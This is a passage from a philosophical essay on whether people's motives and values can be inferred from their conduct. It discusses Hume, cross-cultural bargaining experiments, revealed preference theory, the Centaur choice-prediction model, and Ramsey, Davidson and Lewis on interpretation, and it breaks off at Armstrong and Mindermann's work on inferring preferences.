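Hume was confident that people are alike enough for us to infer their motives from their conduct. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he says that the passions of ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit have been the source of everything people have ever undertaken. He advises anyone who wants to understand the Greeks and Romans to study the French and the English. He thinks we learn nothing new about human nature from history, and that its chief use is to help us discover the principles people share by showing them in many different situations. He calls history's records of wars and intrigues "so many collections of experiments".

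Hume defends this view partly by rejecting the evidence against it. If a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, he says, we would know at once that the traveller was lying, just as if he had told us about centaurs. This may be reasonable when the story is so extreme, but an observer who dismissed every report of unfamiliar motives would never discover that he was wrong about human nature. Hume's sense of what is natural also reflected his time. In *Of the Passions*, he says that men's sentiments have "force and maturity" and women's have "delicacy and softness", and he treats this as a regularity like those of physical nature. A modern reader may suspect that girls' upbringing partly explained the difference.

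Hume accepted that people act differently. He says that the passions are "mixed in various degrees" and that custom and education mould the mind from infancy. His claim is therefore mainly that people share the same *kinds* of motive, so that anyone might act out of pity, vanity or revenge. A further claim would be that these motives have the same *strength* everywhere, so that typical people in any two countries would give up the same share of their income to relieve a stranger's distress. We need shared kinds of motive to understand a foreigner at all, and shared strengths as well to guess which motive probably moved him before we know anything else about him.

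### Fourli

Moral customs differ so much that people may not seem to share even the same kinds of motive. Hume discusses this problem in *A Dialogue*, printed at the end of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. A traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli and its most admired citizen, Alcheic. Alcheic has married his sister, courted a young student, killed an innocent person whom he had a natural duty to protect, and joined a group of conspirators in stabbing a friend who had once saved his life. The narrator accuses Palamedes of making it up, because he thinks such manners are scarcely compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancient Greeks under invented names, with the murder of Caesar added. The narrator has treated a true report as a traveller's lie, so Hume evidently saw that his own rule for rejecting such reports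 could mislead.

The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, although both rise in the same mountain and obey the same gravity. An Athenian who left his newborn child to die would have said that he loved it, and that the poverty it would inherit was worse than a death it could not fear or feel. A modern duellist is proud of his courage and his loyalty to his friends, qualities people have always admired. The narrator concludes that people everywhere praise a quality because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. They disagree because they have different beliefs about what is useful, and because their circumstances make some of these considerations matter more than others. In wartime, for example, people think more highly of military virtues.

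Earlier in the same book, Hume says that we naturally praise gifts to beggars because they seem to relieve distress, but come to regard them as a weakness when we notice that they encourage idleness. Here the explanation is convincing because people's opinion of the gifts changes with their belief about the effects. It is less convincing for the Athenian father, who might have said the same thing if he had only wanted to avoid the expense.

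Palamedes also brings up the ancient philosopher Diogenes, who tried to need nobody, and the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who tried never to forget his own weakness and refused himself even innocent pleasures. Both had many admirers. The narrator answers that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that the natural principles of the mind don't operate regularly in people influenced by religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm. This is a large exception, since religion affects many people's lives. *A Dialogue* is also mainly about what people praise, which may not be what motivates them. For example, we can't tell from the Athenians' statues of Caesar's killers how many Athenians would have joined the plot.

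### Bargaining in fifteen societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all participants in economists' experiments on fairness were university students. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had behaved in much the same way, so the results seemed to apply to people everywhere, much as Hume reasoned from the French and the English to everyone else. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan (2010) later argued that psychology had a similar problem, because researchers had drawn conclusions about the whole species from people in rich Western societies, who are often unusual.

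*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes an attempt to do better, in which twelve field researchers ran a bargaining experiment, the ultimatum game, in fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The sums were worth at least a day's wages, and each pair played once, anonymously. If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it. Students' offers typically average 40 to 45 per cent, and students refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time.

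Across the 564 pairs in the study, average offers ranged from 26 per cent in one society to 58 per cent in another. Refusals varied even more, as a selection of the results shows.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
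| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The researchers had to adapt their instructions to each place, which might explain some of the variation. But Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and graduate students in Los Angeles, and their average offers were 26, 34 and 48 per cent respectively. Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together.

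In no society did people behave as if everyone cared only about money. This agrees with Hume, who thought that people everywhere are both selfish and generous. The results do not support the view that these motives are equally strong everywhere, although offers alone can't show how strong each motive is. A generous offer may come from fairness, or from fear that the other player will refuse. Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned the most money, given how often people in each society refused. In about half of the societies where they could make the comparison, the average offer was clearly higher than the offer that would have earned the most. They acknowledge that the players may just have been very pessimistic about refusals.

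The Au and the Gnau refused offers of more than half the money about as often as they refused low ones. In much of New Guinea, someone who accepts a large gift takes on a debt to the giver. If the players were thinking of this, they had a reason that any student would understand, since most people have at some time turned down a favour because they didn't want to owe one. An observer who knew only students might miss this and think he had found people with an unfamiliar motive. Hume's narrator gives the same kind of explanation for the Athenians, in which we can find the familiar motive only after we have learned the local custom.

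### Eighty thousand people

Small societies may differ more than large ones. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. To measure altruism, they asked people how willing they were to give to good causes, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a comparable sum in their own currency. They had chosen their questions by testing which best predicted how people in Germany behaved in experiments with real stakes.

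About four in five comparisons between pairs of countries showed a statistically significant difference in the average level of a trait. But differences between countries accounted for only 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variation among individuals, depending on the trait (12.3 per cent for altruism), and the rest was between people in the same country. Knowing someone's country therefore reduces the typical error in a guess about his altruism by only about 6 per cent, since √(1 − 0.123) is roughly 0.94. Careless answers exaggerate the differences between individuals, so countries' true share of the variation is probably somewhat larger.

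Countries are also hard to rank by the strength of a motive, because the ranking depends on how researchers ask about it. Falk and colleagues compared their results with those of the World Values Survey, an older international survey. One of its questions, about adventure and risk, comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey of values, which treats the desire for stimulation as a universal value. Across 47 countries, answers to this question correlated at only 0.32 with Falk and colleagues' measure of risk taking (1 would be perfect agreement). For altruism, the two surveys correlated at 0.20 across 35 countries, which could easily have arisen by chance.

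The survey gives better support to Hume's claim that the same motives go with the same acts. In almost all the countries, patient people were more likely to save and had more education, people who liked risk were more likely to work for themselves, and altruistic people were more likely to volunteer and to help strangers. Some of these links are unsurprising, since people who are called altruistic partly because they say they would donate are likely to donate. The link between patience and education tells us more, because the measure of patience didn't include questions about school.

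Neither study could easily have found a kind of motive that its designers had not thought of. Falk and colleagues would have given everyone a score for altruism even in a country where people cared most about the honour of their ancestors. Their results fit the view that people share many kinds of motive, but don't show that Hume's list, or anyone else's, is complete. They do show how much the strength of a motive varies among people who live in the same country and share many customs. An observer who wants to know why a man gave ten pounds to a beggar will learn more from how that man has behaved before than from the average altruism of people in his country.

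## The view that only consistency of choice can be measured

Some economists would advise the observer in the street to stop asking why the man gave. The observer can see what the man could have done with ten pounds and what he did with it, but can't see his pity or vanity. Economists who use *revealed preference* describe a person's preferences solely by what he chooses from the available options, and claim nothing about the state of mind that led to the choice.

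### Economics without motives

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists had long explained purchases by the *utility*, or satisfaction, that buyers got from them, but nobody knew how to measure utility. Some had already dropped amounts of satisfaction and assumed only that each buyer ranks the options. Samuelson wanted to drop the ranking too, because nobody can observe it either, and to reach the same conclusions about demand from assumptions about purchases alone.

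In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), first circulated in 2005, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans and psychological tests to judge economic theories. Suppose a neuroscientist scans the brains of people who give to beggars and concludes that guilt moves them, not pity. Economists can test this conclusion by watching who gives and when, provided that guilt and pity lead people to give in different circumstances. If the two motives always led to the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer would call the new theory vacuous. Noah Smith (2015), in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, quotes their principle that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". Gul and Pesendorfer are happy for economists to take ideas from psychology, as long as they test those ideas against people's choices.

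In *Rational Decisions* (2008), the British economist Ken Binmore warns against reading the word "preference" in its ordinary sense, as the reason for a choice. If a woman chooses bread, he says, we call bread her preference because she chose it. Any number that an economist attaches to the bread only summarises her choices and does not cause them.

An economist of this school can record that the man gives when a colleague is watching and walks past when he is alone, and can use this to predict his future gifts without mentioning vanity. But if we ask what the man cares about and the economist answers that he prefers giving to keeping, we learn only that he gives when he could keep the money.

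### A shopper with two baskets

A choice can only be inconsistent with another choice. Samuelson's main assumption, now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on apples and bread. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. The table shows two ways she might spend her money.

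| | Day | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Monday | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| | Tuesday | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| Consistent | Monday | 6 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 14 |
| | Tuesday | 2 apples, 6 loaves | 10 | 14 |

In the conflicting case, she could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday and kept 2 in change, but she turned it down. On Tuesday she could likewise have afforded Monday's basket, and she turned that down too. If she prefers more to less, no single ranking of the baskets can account for both purchases. In the consistent case, she could not afford either basket on the day she bought the other, so she never turned one down for the other.

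Conflicts can also run through several purchases. Someone might choose apples over bread, bread over cheese, and cheese over apples, without any two of these choices contradicting each other. The *generalised axiom* rules out such circles. Write p₁·x₂ for what the second basket would have cost at the prices of the first day, and so on. The axiom requires that

if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, p₂·x₂ ≥ p₂·x₃, … and pₙ₋₁·xₙ₋₁ ≥ pₙ₋₁·xₙ, then pₙ·xₙ ≤ pₙ·x₁.

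In words, if she could have afforded each basket in the series when she bought the one before it, then the first basket must have cost at least as much as the last on the day she bought the last. Unlike the weak axiom, this condition allows her to be indifferent between two baskets and buy sometimes one and sometimes the other.

Sydney Afriat, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967), proved that passing this test is equivalent to having a ranking that fits. If a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom, there is a formula that gives every possible basket a score, with higher scores for larger baskets, such that the shopper always bought a basket with the highest score she could afford. If her purchases violate the axiom, no such formula exists. Afriat also showed how to construct the formula. For each purchase *i*, we look for a score Uᵢ and a positive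 number λᵢ such that, for every other purchase *j*,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

For the consistent shopper, the bracket is 14 − 10 = 4 in both directions. If we set both λs to 1, the inequalities require only that the scores of her two baskets differ by no more than 4. We could score a basket of *a* apples and *b* loaves as the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, which gives both baskets 10. But the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 3 fits her purchases just as well, and it gives Tuesday's basket 13 and Monday's 10. If we add the 3 to a + 2b instead, those two scores are reversed.

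So even if a shopper's choices are perfectly consistent, we may not be able to tell which of her two baskets she would take if offered either for free. More purchases at other prices would narrow the possibilities, but they would not show that she has a formula for ranking baskets in her head. Afriat proved only that a consistent shopper buys as if she were following one.

Economists have since worked out what purchases to expect under more specific theories, such as theories of how people weigh risks or value the future. Echenique (2019) surveys these results in *New developments in revealed preference theory* and finds that the theories all imply, with various qualifications, that people buy less of a thing when its price is higher. The consistent shopper does this, while the conflicting one buys more when the price is higher.

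### How consistent people are

Few people pass such tests perfectly, so economists need to know how badly people fail. Afriat proposed measuring this by how much a person's budgets must shrink before the conflicts disappear. The shopper whose choices conflicted had 10 to spend and turned down a basket that cost 8. With slightly less than 8, she could not have afforded that basket and the conflict would disappear, so her score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

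In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each had an even chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. The average score was 0.88, so a typical person behaved as if wasting about 12 per cent of the budget. People with more education and higher incomes tended to be more consistent, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

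Choi and colleagues used consistency of choice to measure how well people make decisions. This seems right, and it suggests that the score has little to do with what people value. Someone who knew exactly what he wanted might score poorly because he was bad at arithmetic, while a miser who was good at it would score very well.

James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) made the same point about generosity in *Giving According to GARP* (GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference). They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In some decisions a token was worth three times as much to the stranger as to the student, and in others the reverse was true, so the price of giving varied. Only 18 students violated the axiom, and most of these came so close to satisfying it that Andreoni and Miller counted over 98 per cent of the students as consistent.

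These consistent students wanted very different things. About 23 per cent kept everything, whatever the price of giving. Another 14 per cent always divided the tokens so that both people ended up with the same amount, and another 6 per cent gave all the tokens to whichever person would get more money from them. The rest fell in between. A student who gave everything away in every decision would have passed the test too, so economists can assume rational choice without assuming selfishness.

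Andreoni and Miller therefore learned how much each student gave at each price, which is much more than whether he was consistent. But they could not infer his motive, because concern for the stranger, a sense of fairness and vanity could each produce a consistent set of gifts.

### When is it the same choice?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that we can recognise even consistency by looking only at choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines a dinner guest who is passed a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, so as not to deprive the next person. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore chooses nothing over an apple, but reverses that choice when a second apple is added. Her choices look inconsistent, but they make sense once we know she is being polite.

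In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If he offers you a choice between tea and cocaine, you go home, because you have learned something about him from the offer. Sen concludes that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as what the person is trying to achieve or which rules she follows. If he is right, an economist who wants to measure only consistency must first make assumptions about the mind.

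Sen had also argued that the same choice can come from different attitudes. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discusses the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Suppose each keeps silent because he thinks it wrong to inform on a partner. An economist who inferred their preferences from their silence might conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, when each cares only about his own.

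In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguishes *sympathy*, in which another person's suffering makes us suffer, from *commitment*, in which it doesn't make us feel any worse but we think it wrong and are ready to do something about it. By his own account, Hobbes gave the beggar sixpence out of sympathy. A man who felt no pain at seeing the beggar, but gave because he believed he ought to, would have acted from commitment. If we define a man's preferences by his choices, and then assume he is always better off with what he prefers, we will conclude that both men were serving themselves. Sen thinks economists have often made this mistake. Revealed preference doesn't require it, but gives them no way to notice it.

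The American philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that choices can't reveal preferences unless we also know what people believe. He uses an example from Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both go to the Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than the Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes the Vesuvio better but wrongly thinks it has closed. Like the man who mistook the beggar for an old comrade, Tony will mislead an observer who doesn't know about his mistake. Inferring beliefs and wants together is difficult too, but Hausman's argument requires only that we can't leave beliefs out.

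Hausman adds that people have preferences about many things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate to another but doesn't decide who wins, and a player in a game may care a great deal about which of two moves an opponent makes. An economist can reply that by preference he means what people *would* choose if they had the chance. Hausman answers that nobody has observed these hypothetical choices. We have to predict what a person would do if he believed he had certain options, and that requires claims about his present state of mind.

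Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must take some account of beliefs but denies that this ruins the method. She proposes that they describe the options as the person choosing sees them. Tony thought that one of the restaurants was shut, so he was not choosing between two open ones. Similarly, for Sen's guest, taking the last apple and taking an apple when others remain are different options, and once we distinguish them her choices no longer conflict. On this proposal, economists need to know what people believe about their options, but not their motives for choosing one.

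But if we may describe options as finely as we like, we can remove any conflict between choices. The shopper who bought more of whatever was expensive might have regarded expensive bread and cheap bread as different goods, perhaps because she judged quality by price. Thoma therefore needs a rule for which differences count, and hers is to include any feature that would change the person's choice if she believed it was present or absent. The obvious reason it would change her choice is that she cares about it. An economist who follows the rule will collect much the same information about her concerns that he had hoped to avoid, but classify it as a description of her options.

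Thoma also attacks the alternative. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, she describes a woman who usually drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, we have to rank options such as coffee on an ordinary day and tea before a meeting, covering every circumstance that might matter. Thoma doubts that anyone has such a ranking in mind. On an ordinary morning the woman thinks only that she likes coffee. Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete ranking, but he regards it as an idealisation that works when the circumstances don't vary too much. He points out that her actual choices are no more detailed than her thoughts, since all she has done is drink coffee one day and tea the next. I think this is a difficulty for both sides, because neither what people do nor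 what they think contains the complete ranking that the theory needs.

Critics also object that revealed preference can't explain anything, because if "he prefers giving" means only that he gives, it can't tell us why he gives. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause and can instead show that many choices fit one pattern. The formula for the shopper's baskets would then be a kind of explanation, since it covers her choices on Monday, Tuesday and any other day she shops the same way. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, instead treat preferences as physicists treat electrons, as real things that nobody has seen but that explain what we do see.

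Gul and Pesendorfer also haven't shown that economists should ignore everything except choices. Smith points out that stock prices might swing because investors become more afraid of risk or because they form mistaken expectations, and that we can't tell which from the prices. If surveys of investors' expectations turn out to help predict prices, an economist who ignores the surveys will predict choices less well. Similarly, a man who mentions at breakfast that he feels bad about his bonus may be more likely to give to a beggar at lunchtime, so his remark could help predict what he does even though it isn't a purchase.

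### Predicting choices without a ranking

Gul and Pesendorfer's view gets unexpected support from Centaur, a computer model that predicts people's choices well without specifying what anyone wants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The training adjusted the model to give a higher probability to whatever each person did next.

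Binz and colleagues had kept back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur on. Their results imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported scores of 0.44 and 0.56 as e^−0.44 and e^−0.56.) Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. It also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data, including a game about magic carpets with the same structure as a game about spaceships that was.

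A psychologist who models such a game usually specifies how much the player wants each reward and how he learns where to find it. Nobody specified anything like this for Centaur, and people's choices don't have to be consistent for it to predict them. If enough shoppers behave like the conflicting shopper, it can learn to predict her as readily as the consistent one. Economists who care only about prediction therefore have less reason than Samuelson did to begin with consistency.

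In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think this flexibility disqualifies Centaur as a theory of the mind. They call it a "model of behavior *sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. Serious psychological theories rule out some behavior, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn to predict such people as well as it predicts real ones if someone gave it the data. We therefore can't learn from its success what kind of mind made the choices, just as we couldn't from the shopper's formula.

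Other critics suspected that Centaur hardly used the information about the options. People tend to repeat themselves, so a model might predict the next choice from the previous ones alone. Two studies, each covering four experiments, removed parts of the text, such as the instructions, and found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more thoroughly on fourteen smaller models that they had trained on the same data. In 27 experiments, they replaced the descriptions of the options and their results with uninformative text but left each person's earlier choices in place. The models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance, so they had evidently been using the information about the options.

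Oh and Gobet also found that a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it at predicting how new people would behave in familiar experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using them instead to estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories miss.

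In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that giving language models background information about a person made almost no difference to how well they predicted what he did. The study used a larger collection of experiments, covering about 208,000 people. Various models were given a participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes his medical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires. The models already had his earlier choices in the same experiment, which may have contained most of the information they could use. Or the background information may have been relevant, but the models couldn't make use of it.

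Binz and colleagues' first paper does show how to get from a good prediction to an explanation people can understand. In one experiment, participants read four experts' ratings of each of two products and said which product they preferred. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. According to its description, they counted the favourable ratings and, if the products tied, followed the most reliable expert. This fitted the choices better than the psychologists' theories, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

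The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers changed the rule so that people weigh the two considerations against each other instead of using one only to break ties. The new rule can be stated in one sentence, and it scored 71.7, which is as good as Centaur.

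This is a real discovery about how people use advice, but we can't learn from it what they wanted the product for. The same procedure might one day yield an equally short and accurate rule about gifts to beggars, such as that a certain man gives twice as often when a colleague is watching. To conclude that he wants his colleague's good opinion, as most of us would, we have to assume that he acts in ways that tend to get him what he wants. That assumption isn't part of the rule.

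## The view that conduct shows values only if rationality is assumed

Some philosophers argue that understanding one another depends centrally on assuming that people mostly act sensibly, in ways that tend to get them what they want. They think that without this assumption, an observer could learn nothing about what anyone wants, however long they watched.

### Two unknowns in one act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes Davidson's view that we explain an act by a belief and a desire together. A man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on, and neither would have led him to act without the other. So an observer who sees only the act can attribute almost any desire to the man by adjusting the belief to match. The man with the ten pounds may want the beggar to eat and believe that the beggar will buy food, or he may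 want the beggar dead and believe that the beggar will buy enough drink to kill himself.

The same trade-off arises when we infer how strongly a person wants something. The man who valued a meal for the beggar at 10 and keeping his money at 4 gave because he thought a meal 60 per cent likely. But he would also give if he valued keeping his money at 8 and was 90 per cent sure of the meal (9 against 8), or if he valued keeping it at 1 and thought the chance was only 20 per cent (2 against 1). Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, calls a preference "the resultant of two unknowns". If we knew the strength of the man's beliefs, we could work out the strength of his desires from his choices, and the other way round, but we start out knowing neither.

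### Ramsey's bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. His method requires only a person's choices between bets and outcomes.

It begins with an event that the person thinks exactly as likely as not. The event should be *ethically neutral*, meaning that he doesn't care in itself whether it happens. The fall of a coin will usually do. We offer the man two bets. In the first, the beggar gets a meal if the coin lands heads, and the money is wasted if it lands tails. In the second, heads and tails change places. Suppose he prefers the meal to the waste but doesn't mind which bet he has. If P is the strength of his belief in heads, then

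P × v(meal) + (1 − P) × v(waste) = P × v(waste) + (1 − P) × v(meal),

which simplifies to (2P − 1) × (v(meal) − v(waste)) = 0. The two values differ, so P must be ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the same condition for a belief of one half.

We can now use the coin to measure how much the man wants things. We can call the waste 0 and the meal 10, since the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. If he is indifferent between the beggar getting a cup of tea for certain and the coin bet between meal and waste, the tea is worth 5. A coin bet between the tea and the waste is then worth 2.5, and one between the tea and the meal is worth 7.5. With enough bets, we can place anything he cares about on the scale, including keeping his ten pounds.

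Once we have the scale, we can measure his other beliefs. We look for some certain outcome, S, that he finds exactly as good as making the gift. The strength of his belief that the gift will buy a meal is then

(v(S) − v(waste)) ÷ (v(meal) − v(waste)).

If S is worth 6, he thinks the chance is 6 in 10.

Ramsey had to assume a lot to get these numbers. The man must choose whatever has the highest expected value, and his choices must be consistent, even across endless bets that nobody will ever offer him. He must not enjoy or disapprove of gambling for its own sake, and he must trust us to pay. Davidson adds that hoping for the prize must not make him think heads more likely. Ramsey also needs an ethically neutral event, meaning one the man cares about only because of the prizes that depend on it. A gardener who wants rain, for example, may like a bet on rain more or less than its prizes alone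 would suggest. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott proves a new theorem intended to avoid the assumption of neutrality.

In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating the probabilities he had measured as psychological quantities. He now treated them as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

We can test some of these assumptions. Davidson, who ran experiments on decision-making early in his career, says that people seldom fit the theory perfectly but don't often depart from it absurdly. However, no choice between bets could show that a person picks the one with the *highest* expected value. Suppose a perverse man hates the thought of the beggar eating and always picks the bet with the lowest expected value. If his values are the reverse of a kind and rational man's, the highest total becomes the lowest, so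 the two men make the same choices. His choices are therefore just as consistent, and anyone using Ramsey's method would wrongly conclude that he wants the beggar to eat.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Ramsey also assumed that we know what the options mean to the person choosing. Davidson thinks this assumes too much, because we usually find out exactly what someone wants by understanding what he says. That makes the meaning of his words a third unknown. Davidson proposes to start only from the fact that a person would rather have one sentence true than another, before we know what either sentence means.

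For this he uses a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey that does without bets. It measures how welcome the news would be that a sentence is true. If we give a score of 0 to news that was bound to be true anyway, the scores d for any sentence S and its opposite must balance:

P(S) × d(S) + P(not S) × d(not S) = 0.

In one of Davidson's examples, a man would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. If each piece of news scores 1 and news of a war would score −9,999, he must think peace 9,999 times as likely as war. If the news that he won't find a quarter would score only −0.001, he must think he is 1,000 times as likely not to find one as to find one. We can therefore infer his beliefs from his preferences without asking him about them.

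To get from these scores to what the man means and values, we have to connect his sentences with the world, and Davidson thinks we can do this only by supposing that he is a good deal like us. If he accepts a certain sentence when it is raining near him and not otherwise, we take it to mean that it is raining, because that is what we would believe in his place. We also assume that his beliefs are mostly consistent. Davidson calls this the *principle of charity*, though he came to prefer "rational accommodation". He applies it to wants as well as beliefs. We have to suppose that the same things cause similar wants in both of us, not in every case but in "enough to give point to our differences". (He counts wanting, cherishing and thinking something obligatory as evaluative attitudes alike, so he does not separate wanting from valuing as Watson does.)

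Davidson says that charity is "the only policy available if we want to understand other people", although the word suggests that we could choose to be less generous. We can make sense of a man who wants to stay dry, sees the rain and forgets his umbrella. But if nothing he did ever suited the wants and beliefs we attributed to him, we would have no reason to attribute those rather than any others. On Davidson's view, he would then have no wants or beliefs for us to be wrong about, because only creatures whose attitudes form a roughly rational pattern have them.

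A critic could object that Davidson has confused what interpreters need to assume with what people are like. Some creatures may have wants that we could never identify. Davidson would ask what "wants" means here, and it is hard to answer without describing something that tends to make a creature act in ways that suit it. But his argument seems to require only modest common ground. If a foreigner shared our interest in food, warmth and the safety of children, that would be enough for us to discover that he disagreed with us about divorce or gifts to beggars. Charity also carries a risk that Hume's narrator ran when he explained the customs of Athens. If we always look for a familiar value behind a strange act, we will usually find one, whether or not it motivated the person.

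### Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis gives the most explicit list of what an interpreter has to assume. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of the particles in his body, but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts could settle these things, not how we could find them out in practice. He answers that the facts settle them together with six principles.

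| Principle | What an account of Karl should look like |
|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has led |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
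| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours |

The first two principles, charity and rationalization, contribute most to determining what Karl wants. Under charity, we should attribute to him the beliefs we would have formed in his position, including mistaken ones if his evidence was misleading. There should also be some set of basic values that would lead approximately to our desires when combined with our beliefs, and to Karl's when combined with his. Lewis says "approximately" because desires also depend on upbringing, and Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. Rationalization means that Karl's action should have the highest expected value, given his own beliefs and desires, of the actions available to him. This would rule out the perverse man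 whom Ramsey's method could not detect.

Lewis draws these principles from a common-sense theory of persons that he says everyone already holds, not from observing Karl. He says this theory defines what we mean by belief and desire. Karl might turn out to have no desires, but any he has must more or less conform to the theory.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decides that he was wrong to consider Karl alone. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In every calculator of that model, a certain state of the circuits counts as having a particular number in register 17. We say the same of the faulty one when it is in that state, even if the usual effects don't follow. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if it doesn't lead him to do anything about it. So what a person wants could depend a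 little on what other people are like.

Lewis accepts that the principles may conflict, so that no account of a person satisfies them all. In such cases, possibly including the confused desires of a compulsive thief, there may be no single right answer. But he refuses to believe that two quite different accounts could both satisfy every principle perfectly. A proof that they could, he says, would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. This makes his position very hard to refute. It also shows how heavily he relies on the principles, since he looks for another one whenever Karl's conduct and physical make-up don't settle which account is right.

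Davidson and Lewis disagree about much else, but both hold that anyone who infers values from conduct relies on a standard of what makes sense that does not come from the conduct itself. Neither proved that this standard is indispensable, though two researchers later did so for a simplified case.

### Policies, planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a computer program that infers what a person wants by observing him. Designers of such programs usually assume that the person is rational, apart from random mistakes. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what could be learned without this assumption.

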